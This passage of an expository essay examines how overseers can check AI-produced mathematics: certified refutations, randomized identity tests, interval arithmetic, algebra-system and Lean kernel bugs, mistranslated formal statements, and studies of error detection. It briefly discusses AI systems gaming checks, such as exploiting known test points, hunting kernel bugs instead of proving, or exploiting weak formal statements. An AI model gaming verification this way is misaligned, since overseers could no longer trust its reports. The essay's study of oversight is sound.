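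Early proof formats recorded only the new conditions, so the checker had to work out which earlier conditions each one came from. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016), in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, added that information in the order the checker needs it ("condition 5 uses conditions 1 and 3"). Their fast checker got through 280 proofs in 14 minutes, while a leading checker that had to search for the earlier conditions took more than a day. Checking became so simple that a working checker fits in 25 lines of Python.

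Cruz-Filipe and colleagues also used the proof assistant Coq to produce a checker that is formally proven to accept only correct refutations. It was fast enough to confirm the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples. The check starts from the solver's formula, so a reader still has to trust the 19-line program that wrote the formula.

Even after compression with both methods designed for this kind of proof and general-purpose tools, the original still took up 14 terabytes. Heule and colleagues instead published 68 gigabytes of instructions for splitting the problem into cases. A reader can use these to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor hours and check it in another 16,000. Szeider (2026) reports in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* that the link to the archive was dead by August 2026, which made regenerating the proof harder.

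Checking has become much faster, though. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) notes that checking a proof in the modern format can take less time than finding it. Szeider's own tool checks the proof while the solver is still writing it and stores none of it. The result is a theorem in Lean that other proofs can use. Szeider tested it on a problem about equally spaced numbers. If we colour the numbers from 1 to n red or blue, how large must n be before there are always three equally spaced red numbers or 18 equally spaced blue ones? The answer is 312:

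| Problem | Evidence that a colouring exists | Evidence that none exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples | 7,824 bits, for n = 7,824 | Almost 200 terabytes, for n = 7,825 |
| Equally spaced numbers | 311 bits, for n = 311 | 25.9 terabytes, for n = 312 |

Solving the second problem took 4,045 hours of processor time, and checking the result in Lean took 1,087. Researchers have also applied the method to smaller problems. *Biplanar graphs with independence number two are 9-colorable* (2026), for example, used Szeider's tool to combine 3,275 refutations into a single theorem.

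If nothing is stored, a sceptic who wants to repeat the check has to solve the whole problem again. Szeider had this difficulty with a result about hexagons. The tool accepted 174 terabytes of proofs, but an early version had recorded the checks in a way that made them logically incompatible. Szeider doesn't claim the combined theorem, because repairing the record would mean solving everything again.

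### Testing an identity at random points

For some identities, an overseer can settle for a quick test with a small risk of error. Suppose we want to know whether the determinant of Alpöge's Jacobian map really is −2 everywhere, without expanding it. We can pick a point and calculate. At (1, 1, 0), the three rows of derivatives are (13, 41, 8), (30, 52, 12) and (−4, −3, −1), and the determinant is

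13 × (−16) − 41 × 18 + 8 × 118 = −208 − 738 + 944 = −2

If the identity were false, the determinant plus 2 would be a polynomial that is not zero everywhere, but it could still be zero at a randomly chosen point. In one variable, a polynomial of degree 18 is zero at no more than 18 points, and the Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this to several variables. If we draw each coordinate independently at random from a million values, a false identity of degree at most 18 passes with a probability of at most 18 in a million. Testing a second random point reduces this bound to about 3 in 10 billion.

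The 18 comes from knowing only that no component of the map has degree above 7. Gao gives the actual degrees as 7, 6 and 4. Differentiating lowers each by one, so the determinant has degree at most 6 + 5 + 3 = 14, and the limit for one point is 14 in a million.

Checking an identity at random points has a known limit on false acceptance, which few checks of mathematical work have. The limit holds only if the AI system cannot predict the points. A system that knew them in advance could make a formula false without detection by adding a term that is zero at all of them. The limit applies to how often a false identity would pass. The probability that an identity that passed is false also depends on how often the system offers false ones.

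Random testing is most useful when the full expansion has too many terms to write down. The Jacobian determinant is small enough to expand, and Gao's verification files use exact arithmetic throughout and no random tests.

### Interval arithmetic

A claim about a continuous range of numbers covers infinitely many cases, so testing points one by one can't prove it. Computers also round most decimals, so a value that looks slightly positive may be slightly negative. Interval arithmetic deals with both problems by calculating with ranges. The software rounds the lower end of each range down and the upper end up, so the true value always lies inside.

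For example, is x³ − 3x + 3 positive for every x from 0 to 1? On that range, x³ lies between 0 and 1 and −3x lies between −3 and 0. The whole expression therefore lies between 0 and 4, which doesn't settle whether it can be zero. The range is too wide because the calculation allows x to be 0 in one term and 1 in the other. Splitting it in half solves the problem:

| Range of x | x³ | −3x | x³ − 3x + 3 |
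|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to ½ | 0 to 0.125 | −1.5 to 0 | 1.5 to 3.125 |
| ½ to 1 | 0.125 to 1 | −3 to −1.5 | 0.125 to 2.5 |

Both results are above zero, so two short calculations prove the claim for infinitely many numbers. The list of subranges is the certificate. Thomas Hales used interval arithmetic for many of the inequalities in the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres.

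The method fails when the claim is only just true. If the smallest value of an expression is exactly zero, no amount of splitting will produce ranges that all stay above zero, and the overseer needs an algebraic argument, such as writing the expression as a sum of squares.

### When the software is wrong

All these checks rely on software when the numbers get large. In 2013 three Spanish mathematicians were trying to extend a 1961 theorem that certain determinants are always positive. They suspected that the same was true of a larger family and searched for a negative determinant as a counterexample. Durán, Pérez and Varona (2013) describe in *Misfortunes of a mathematicians' trio using Computer Algebra Systems* how one of them found several with Mathematica, a commercial algebra system. Another used a rival system, Maple, and found that they were not counterexamples.

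Mathematica then also produced "counterexamples" to the 1961 theorem, and it gave different answers when it repeated the same computation. To isolate the fault, the three mathematicians built a 14 × 14 matrix of very large integers. Mathematica calculated its determinant as about −3.3 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸ and then as about −8.2 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸. Maple and a third system, Sage, both gave about 2.0 × 10⁹⁷⁶². Mathematica's answers were more than a million times too large in magnitude and had the wrong sign, and the search for counterexamples depended only on the sign.

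The calculation used only integers, so rounding did not cause the error. Anyone who had relied on Mathematica alone would have accepted a false counterexample, even though the check was routine. The bug affected versions 8 to 9.0.1, over almost three years.

Checking a result in a second system helps because unrelated programs are unlikely to make the same mistake. This isn't a guarantee, since different systems sometimes share underlying code, and Sage has had its own determinant bug, which *Beyond the black box* (2016) describes. A third option is to use slower software that has been formally proved correct. *Applications of the Gauss-Jordan algorithm, done right* (2014) does this for determinants and discusses the Mathematica bug, but reports that Sage was much faster.

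An overseer can also test a large determinant with little work by repeating the calculation with remainders. The overseer picks a random prime between one and two billion, replaces every entry by its remainder after division by that prime, and compares the resulting determinant with the claimed answer, again up to multiples of the prime. A wrong answer passes only if the prime divides the error. Mathematica's errors were below 10⁹⁷⁶⁹, so each was divisible by at most 1,085 primes above a billion. There are about 47 million primes to choose from, so each wrong answer would have passed with probability below 1 in 40,000.

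Exact fractions also prevent rounding errors. Many solvers for linear inequalities use rounded decimals, and McConnell and colleagues mention cases where popular ones fail. If a Farkas multiplier should be 1/3 and the solver returns 0.333, the left sides don't quite cancel and the certificate doesn't prove a contradiction. Recalculating the multipliers as fractions lets the overseer confirm that the sum is a contradiction.

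The checkers can have bugs too. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) reports that one of its authors used to say checkers are simple enough for people to assume they are right. The paper instead proves them correct. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) supports that caution, reporting errors in three proof checkers and five solvers. One widely used checker accepted a "proof" whose final step cited no earlier conditions. The proof claimed that "a or b" and "not a or b" contradict each other, although both hold whenever b is true. Another program read the number −010 as −8, because some programming languages treat a leading zero as a sign of base eight.

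Several of the solvers reported that a problem had no solution when it had one. Without a certificate, a user who gets this wrong answer has nothing to check.

Philipp had AI agents write new checkers and required a formal proof that each was sound. Most formats had two checkers, built with different tools, and neither accepted any of the bad certificates. A proven checker can still report the wrong result. In one test, Philipp's team swapped the commands that report success and failure. The altered program printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected, yet it still passed formal verification because the proof covered the calculation but not the message. The agents then extended the proof to cover the choice of message.

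One of the faulty solvers produced a valid proof for the wrong problem. Its input contained a temporary assumption, followed by an instruction to withdraw it. The solver ignored the instruction and wrote a correct proof of a contradiction that depended on the assumption. Philipp's verified checker correctly accepted the proof, because the formula it was given was unsatisfiable.

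## Whether proof assistants remove the difference

A solver's certificate covers one narrow kind of claim, while a proof assistant can check a proof of almost anything mathematicians can state precisely. In 2026 AI systems began writing machine-checkable proofs for research mathematics on a large scale. If a computer can check a proof of any length, an overseer may no longer have much reason to prefer counterexamples.

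### What the kernel checks

Lean treats a proof as an object that a program can inspect. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Suppose we have a proof of "if 40 is even, then 40² is even" and a proof that 40 is even. Applying the first to the second gives a proof that 40² is even. If the second proof showed only that 38 is even, Lean would reject the combination, because the first proof needs a proof that 40 is even.

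A proof of a universal claim is a function that takes any object and returns a proof that the object has the claimed property. A proof that a counterexample exists is usually a pair, consisting of the object and a proof that it lacks the property.

Lean's kernel is the small program that tests whether the pieces fit. People and AI systems rarely write proof objects directly. They write shorter instructions, such as "simplify both sides", which other software turns into a proof object for the kernel to check. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), calls that software "untrusted by design", because the kernel has to reject its mistakes.

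The kernel checks every step by the same rules, so small chances of error don't add up as they did in the earlier model of a 500-step proof. It rejects a gap at step 400 as reliably as a gap at step 4, whether a professor or a language model wrote the step.

### What people still have to judge

People still have to judge statement fidelity, since a single bad definition can make a formal statement trivial to prove.

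Suppose someone asks an AI system to prove the twin prime conjecture, and the system's Lean file begins by defining two natural numbers p and q as "close" if they are different and p − q is at most 2. The file then proves that for every N there are close primes above N. The definition of "close" includes primes that are far apart, though it looks right because two different primes above 2 are both odd and can't differ by 1. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so a subtraction that would go below zero gives 0. In Lean, 101 − 1,009 = 0, so 101 and 1,009 count as close. The proof only has to take any prime above N as p and any larger prime as q, and Euclid showed over 2,000 years ago that such primes always exist. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, because the theorem as written is true.

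Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately set a similar trap using Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Replacing an exact equation with a truncated subtraction made the pair 3 and 3 "work" for every even number from 6 upwards. Six kernels accepted the proof, but an exact test of 999,998 even numbers found that the pair was wrong for all but one.

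An expert would probably notice either trick, because the definitions are short. Kevin Buzzard's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) describes harder cases. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, rests on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that mathlib doesn't yet contain. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

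Buzzard thinks the best evidence that those definitions are correct is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. If a definition described the wrong group, the correct one would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But the proof doesn't rule out a definition that lets in too many groups, since that would make the theorem easier to prove.

Overseers also need to look for added axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. A file that adds the twin prime conjecture as an axiom can "prove" it in one line. Added axioms are easy to find, because Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem and most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard ones.

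Someone also has to build the code by running Lean on all the files and checking that it reports no errors. Buzzard does this in a sandbox that isolates the code from the rest of the computer. A successful build may still prove less than a reader expects. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its results in October, and Buzzard reports that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

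### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The kernel can be wrong too. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" in Lean. The official kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

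According to de Moura, the proof relied on two unrelated bugs. The official kernel failed to check certain parts of one complicated type of definition. Nanoda did check them, but its own bug made it accept the bad expression the proof had put there. Nanoda's bug had been fixed about a week before anyone reported the kernel's, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have caught the problem. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a short version of the faulty proof.

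Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson, although the mistakes came from a deliberate search for bugs, not from a proof that anyone had relied on.

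A directly checkable counterexample would have avoided the problem. If Kumar had offered a number whose sequence returns to its starting point without reaching 1, anyone could have checked this with a calculator. A number whose sequence grows forever would still have needed a proof.

Lean's developers responded by building checkers that are themselves proven correct. Joachim Breitner supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a kernel with a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) notes that the proof assumes ordinary set theory is consistent, and that the software that turns con-leche's code into a running program could have bugs. To reduce the risk of such bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a different programming language, and then proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same algorithm.

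The motive was partly a fear that AI systems might look for kernel bugs instead of writing the proofs they were asked for. In December, Breitner called this concern theoretical, having seen no AI agent try it without being told to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

### The Riemann hypothesis

The strongest case for formal checking came on 20 November 2026, when Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no paper to referee. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 100 pages a day, a referee would have needed almost seven years to read them once.

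The Lean community certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) follows four questions that Buzzard published eight days earlier: is the statement right, does the code compile, does it prove that statement, and is the proof valid?

The statement was already part of mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. In words, the statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The statement excludes 1 because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, even though the zeta function has no finite value there.

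The theorem in Alpöge's files could still have meant something else under the same name. To rule this out, volunteers made a file containing only mathlib's statement, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same export, which is a plain list of definitions and proofs that can't run commands. The independent checkers worked from this list, so malicious code in the original files could not have affected them.

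| Checker | How it differs from the others | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Every Lean user relies on it | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | Separately written | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| lean4lean | Closely follows the official kernel's design | Accepted all files, five of them after a time limit was raised |
| con-leche | Has a proof of its own consistency | Accepted in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
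| con-ron | A translation of con-leche | Accepted |

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides most of these details and also confirms that the proof uses only the three standard axioms. Claude wrote both the proof and con-leche, so the checks were not completely independent of the proof's author. But nanoda, which was written by people, gave the same result.

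The release also proves four related statements, including the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are similar to the zeta function. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the files, shows that these four statements are defined in the release and not in mathlib. They therefore needed a closer reading. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein published an explanation of why the definitions express the intended statements, along with a separate run of the checks.

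On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a proof of the same five statements in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all the checkers accepted this version too. The shorter proof mainly helps people who want to understand the argument. It adds little reason to believe the theorem, since the kernel had already accepted the long one.

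That work has only begun. By 22 November, Rubinstein's guide to the proof was 265 pages long but still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove, because the corresponding parts of the Lean code had not yet been translated into ordinary mathematical language. In October, Buzzard had written more generally in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026) that a formalised AI proof can give "super-human confidence" in a result but few clues about where its ideas came from.

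Torres reports that Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft of an informal proof of the same hypothesis appeared on the same day as Alpöge's proof, and that within hours readers using AI models had pointed out problems in the draft. By contrast, mathematicians accepted Alpöge's proof, which nobody had read, because they could check it without reading it.

### What formalising Fermat's Last Theorem did to the cost

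Until recently, formal proofs took too much work to be a practical alternative to easily checked counterexamples. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) writes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years and was 500,000 lines long. An overseer could hardly ask for that much work on every AI proof.

On 4 September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. By Hales's account, the project produced 13 million lines in 11 days, which is more than a million lines a day, compared with about 25,000 a year for each person working on Kepler. Line counts exaggerate the gap, because AI-written code can be very repetitive, as the shortened Riemann proof showed. Still, 11 days is a short time to formalize a theorem this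 difficult, which Buzzard had been working on for years.

Anthropic's system had a known proof to follow. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), it used a 1995 exposition of the argument by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. So the project shows that translating a good proof now takes little human labour, but it doesn't show the same for finding one. It also doesn't measure how often AI systems fail when the written proof has gaps.

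Length no longer makes an unnoticed error more likely, but it can still be an obstacle because long proofs take more computing power to check. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat code, the computer quickly ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough. In October de Moura knew of a project with more than 50 million lines and of proposals for libraries of over a billion. He wrote that the current methods for running outside checkers could not handle projects that large.

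### A dispute about Connes's rigidity conjecture

A Lean proof can settle whether the steps are valid while people still disagree about what it proves. In August OpenAI published a counterexample to a conjecture of Alain Connes about infinite groups. Every group has a group von Neumann algebra, an infinite system of operators that reflects how the group's elements combine. Different groups often have the same algebra. Connes conjectured that this can't happen for groups with two properties. The first is that every element g except the identity has infinitely many conjugates, which are the elements hgh⁻¹ for h in the group. The second is Kazhdan's property (T), a strong form of rigidity.

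In *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, Weisstein describes OpenAI's counterexample as an infinite family of different groups that have both properties and the same algebra. The counterexample came with 37,000 lines of Lean.

J. L. Nielsen objected that one of the groups lacks the required properties. On 13 September theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted Nielsen's abstract on Mastodon without assessing it. In the abstract, Nielsen claims that the construction fails for two independent reasons and that the conjecture "remains open". It is unclear what specialists thought of the objection, and none seems to have endorsed it.

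Nielsen also reports formalising both failures in Lean, without errors or placeholders. If Lean is consistent and neither side added axioms, there can't be valid proofs both that a group has a property and that it lacks it. So either the two files define the group or the property differently, or one of them doesn't prove what its author says it does. A specialist could start with the definitions and final statements, without first reading all 37,000 lines.

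Anthropic has published a separate pair of groups in *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*. An element of the first group is a pair (n, g), where n is a list of four whole numbers and g is a certain kind of 4 × 4 matrix of whole numbers. In the second group, n is shifted by half of another list, calculated from g. This changes the group, but the algebra contains enough extra functions to undo the shift.

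Part of the proof that the groups differ is a count. There are 15 ways to choose v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄ from 0 and 1 without making them all 0. If the groups were the same, known theorems would imply that v₁v₃ + v₂v₄ is even for either eight of these choices or none, but it is even for nine. Anyone can check that count, but the proof also cites published theorems, for example to show that the groups have property (T). So this is a theorem-dependent counterexample, even though the groups are explicit.

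If Anthropic's proof is correct, the conjecture is false whether or not OpenAI's groups are counterexamples. But the two constructions look similar enough to share a central idea, so they may not be fully independent evidence.

### Two versions of the Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, led to a different dispute. In September the company published a paper, along with Lean code, that shows how a solution can "blow up", with speeds that become infinite in a finite time. In October Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the paper with the code in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* and found that they don't contain the same argument.

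One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function's first m derivatives by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5, because the two proofs add up infinitely many terms in different ways. The paper's terms shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency, while Lean's shrink like the inverse fourth power. Both sums are finite, but the faster decay uses an extra derivative. Bastounis and colleagues also found an estimate of the fluid's pressure that has different bounds and proofs in the paper and the code.

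They give a simpler example of how this can happen. Consider the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A user gave ChatGPT a "proof" that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, since at x = 0 the product is −1 and the original expression is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof of the claim with the correct factors, even though the user's argument was wrong.

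Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean shows the Navier–Stokes theorem to be correct. They take no position on whether OpenAI's written proof is correct, but they argue that the Lean code can't establish that it is. An overseer who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the code, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's lemma with m + 4 derivatives has to check that lemma separately.

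People also disagreed about whether OpenAI had answered the right question. Hales calls the theorem "forced blowup", because it allows an outside force to act on the fluid. Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seemed eligible for the problem's million-dollar prize, but only through a controversial loophole. A proof assistant can't check whether the theorem is what the people who wrote the prize rules had in mind.

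### How often formal statements are wrong

Benchmarks provide evidence on mistranslation, because they pair thousands of ordinary problems with Lean statements for AI systems to prove. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, examined 13 versions of five benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems in all. They wrote programs that look for risky patterns, such as division by a number that might be zero. Each program tries to prove that the danger can't arise, and reports the statement only if the proof attempt fails. Other programs search for values that make a statement false, or for conditions that nothing can satisfy.

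This produced 4,833 findings. The most common kinds were:

| Finding | Number | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Possible division by zero | 1,518 | Lean gives 2/0 the value 0 |
| Subtraction that may go below zero | 796 | Lean gives 2 − 3 the value 0 |
| A function used outside its normal range | 540 | Lean gives √−1 the value 0 |
| Division of whole numbers | 538 | Lean drops the remainder |
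| Added axioms or placeholders | 199 | A system can cite them in place of a proof |
| Counterexamples | 79 | The statement is false |

Most findings are warnings and may be harmless, but in 398 cases the programs supplied a machine-checkable certificate that the problem was real. Neither number gives an error rate, because many of the versions contain the same problems. More than half of the certified cases came from one benchmark, ProverBench, which accounted for all 199 added axioms and placeholders.

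Programs like these can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also describe statements that leave out a condition, drop half of the question or use the wrong type of number. In one, the conditions contradicted each other, so the theorem applied to nothing and was easy to prove. They mention that an AI system, Aristotle, solved one of Erdős's problems in a weaker form than he had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation until the system found a trivial proof.

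Mistakes can also make a problem impossible. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two AI provers 20 statements with certified faults, and neither prover solved any. After the statements were corrected, one prover solved three and the other two.

Two other audits do give rates. *Ground False* examined 367 statements from the benchmark ProofNet and found that 104 were false and 100 more were unfaithful in some other way, 56% in total. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* found mismatches in more than half the problems in another benchmark. These rates probably overstate the risk for a famous theorem, whose statement many experts will read.

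*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) is a better guide to careful work. People wrote and reviewed Lean statements of 50 theorems. Even after this review, AI models found errors in 11 of the 50 translations. In seven other cases the translation was fine, but the published theorem was false as written because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one.

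### How much of the difference is left

The length of a proof is largely no longer a worry once the proof is formal and its statement is right. The Riemann hypothesis is a universal claim with a 17-million-line proof, yet the evidence for it is stronger than the public evidence for OpenAI's counterexample to Connes's conjecture. The number of steps matters little here because the Riemann hypothesis has a one-line statement that uses definitions other people had already written and checked. The dispute over Connes's conjecture, by contrast, is about whether particular groups have the properties they are supposed to have.

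Counterexamples depend on faithful definitions just as much as proofs do. Buzzard shows how easily Fermat's Last Theorem can be misstated in Lean by letting a, b and c be any natural numbers. In Lean these include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. An AI system could disprove this version in one line, and the kernel would correctly accept the disproof. In general, a statement is easy to prove if a translation error makes it too weak, and easy to refute if the error makes it too strong. A system that looks for the easiest way to settle a question may therefore find the translation error before it makes any progress on the intended problem.

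A counterexample like this makes the error visible, because anyone who sees the three zeros will realise that Fermat did not mean to include them. Readers will not see the error in the false twin prime theorem unless they ask which primes it uses, and that may be hard to answer if the proof has thousands of lines.

An overseer also doesn't need the formal statement when a counterexample can be checked directly. Anyone can check Alpöge's map by hand against Keller's original question, so a bug in Lean or a bad definition in mathlib wouldn't matter. Not every explicit object has this advantage. Anthropic's two groups can be written in a couple of lines, but nobody can tell by looking at them whether they have property (T).

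## Experiments on how well people and models catch errors

A checker's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong mathematical arguments it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct ones it rejects. One rate means little without the other. For example, a checker that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero.

### Mathematicians and students judging proofs

In an eye-tracking experiment at Loughborough University, 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates judged six short proofs, three of which had clear mistakes. The mathematicians rejected the flawed proofs in all 36 cases, while the undergraduates accepted them in 28 of 54 cases (52%).

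One of the flawed proofs was meant to show that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The theorem is true, but the proof relied on the claim that every number with this remainder has a prime factor with the same remainder. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3. Eight of the 18 undergraduates accepted the proof.

Mathematicians may sometimes accept wrong proofs, even though the 36 judgements contained no errors. If the judgements were independent, a false acceptance rate of 8% would still produce no errors about one time in 20. The proofs were also only a few lines long, far shorter than most research proofs.

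The two groups took about the same time to read the proofs, but the mathematicians' eyes moved between lines about 50% more often. Most of the extra movement was back and forth between neighbouring lines. In the proof about primes, it was greatest where a line needed an unstated reason. The mathematicians were probably trying to supply the missing reasons themselves, which takes more work in a long proof than in a calculation that shows every step.

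On the other three proofs, the mathematicians split 7 to 5, 5 to 7 and 6 to 6. One of these was meant to show that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. It went straight from n × n = 3x to the conclusion that 3 divides n. That step is valid because 3 is prime, but the proof left this reason out, and the same step fails for 4, which divides 6 × 6 but not 6. Five mathematicians accepted the proof and seven rejected it. We can't count either group as mistaken without deciding how much an author may leave out.

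Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) found the same kind of disagreement in a larger study, *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, in which 109 research mathematicians judged one proof from undergraduate calculus. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who accepted it were less confident than those who rejected it, but they usually kept their view after reading an objection other mathematicians had raised. They may have thought the objection was fair but too minor to matter.

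Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians. The mathematicians largely agreed about the typical proofs but disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one.

A reader's judgment of a proof can also depend on who they think wrote it. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof* describes interviews with nine mathematicians, who judged identical arguments differently depending on whether they thought a mathematician or a student had written them. Knowing that an AI system wrote a proof might similarly make an overseer too strict or too lenient.

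People can also reach a correct verdict for the wrong reason. Weber (2008) describes an earlier experiment in which 13 undergraduates assessed a flawed proof. Seven accepted it and six rejected it, but only two of those six had a valid mathematical reason.

### Correct counterexamples that people reject

People don't always find a correct counterexample convincing. In *On Convincing Power of Counterexamples*, Buchbinder and Zazkis (2024) showed practising and prospective secondary-school mathematics teachers counterexamples supposedly written by students.

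One claim was that n² + n + 17 is prime for every natural number n. A student group answered that n = 16 gives 289, which is 17 × 17. Almost all the teachers accepted this counterexample, though many wanted to know how the group had found 16 and whether there were other exceptions. The teachers were more enthusiastic about a second answer, which replaced n with 17k and showed that the result is always divisible by 17.

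The other claim was that a quadrilateral with equal diagonals must have at least one pair of equal opposite sides. To refute it, a student called Dina suggested drawing two equal diagonals that cut each other into four parts of different lengths, then joining their ends. Her construction is correct, but only about a quarter of the teachers accepted it. Many wanted a drawing, and some doubted that a description without specific measurements could be a counterexample.

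Dina's description is easy to turn into a counterexample that can be checked directly. Let both diagonals be 7 units long and cross at right angles, with the crossing point dividing one into 1 and 6 and the other into 2 and 5. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared lengths of the four sides, in order around the figure, are 5, 40, 61 and 26. No two sides are equal, so the claim is false.

Buchbinder and Zazkis found that teachers who sketched the figure were more likely to accept Dina's answer. So an AI system may have fewer correct counterexamples rejected if it supplies a specific object as well as a general recipe. But the teachers were assessing students' work, so some may have rejected the answer as incomplete without believing that the claim was true. Both claims were false and all three answers were correct, so we can't estimate from these results how often teachers would accept a wrong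 counterexample.

### Models judging written solutions

Language models can check far more solutions than people can, but their published scores often don't show which kind of error they make. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on correct and flawed solutions in mathematics, science, medicine, programming and other subjects. A model had to classify each solution as correct or flawed and, if it was flawed, identify the error that an expert had recorded.

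One dataset contained 191 correct and 191 flawed solutions to graduate-level science questions. Experts had written the flawed ones. The best model had an F1 score of 0.799, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines two shares, which are how many of the accepted solutions are correct and how many of the correct solutions the checker accepts. The formula is

F1 = 2 × correct acceptances / (2 × correct acceptances + false acceptances + false rejections)

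Two very different checkers could get this score:

| | False acceptances | False rejections | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient checker | 96 of 191 | 0 of 191 | 0.799 |
| Strict checker | 0 of 191 | 64 of 191 | 0.799 |
| Checker that accepts everything | 191 of 191 | 0 of 191 | 0.667 |

An overseer who wants to avoid false acceptances could rely on the strict checker but not the lenient one, and F1 scores don't reflect this difference.

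On the same dataset, the best model identified the error in 69% of the flawed solutions. When Recchia and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 a correct solution along with the flawed one, its description of the first error matched the expert's in 79% of cases. On mathematics problems that needed a known theorem, the best model identified 87% of the errors.

Models did much worse when a bad argument had a correct conclusion. In one test, they read arguments that reached the right verdict on whether a program was correct but misdescribed its errors. The best model found the fault in 40% of these arguments, and human experts found it in 26%. A wrong proof of a true theorem, such as the one about primes in the Loughborough experiment, poses the same difficulty, because testing the theorem itself won't reveal the error in the proof.

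These scores come from models now well behind the best available, so current models may do considerably better. Many of the errors were also planted by experts or by models told to introduce them, and may differ from the errors a system makes when trying to produce a convincing proof.

### Ten research problems at a time

A series of trials called First Proof gives AI systems research problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions they haven't published. *First Proof* (2026) describes the first ten problems. The organisers put encrypted answers online and let anyone try the problems for a week in February, but didn't grade the results.

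For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic systems built on publicly available models. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. The systems produced 39 solutions, and two or three referees read each one without knowing which system had written it. The human proofs were at most eight pages long, and the systems could use up to 12.

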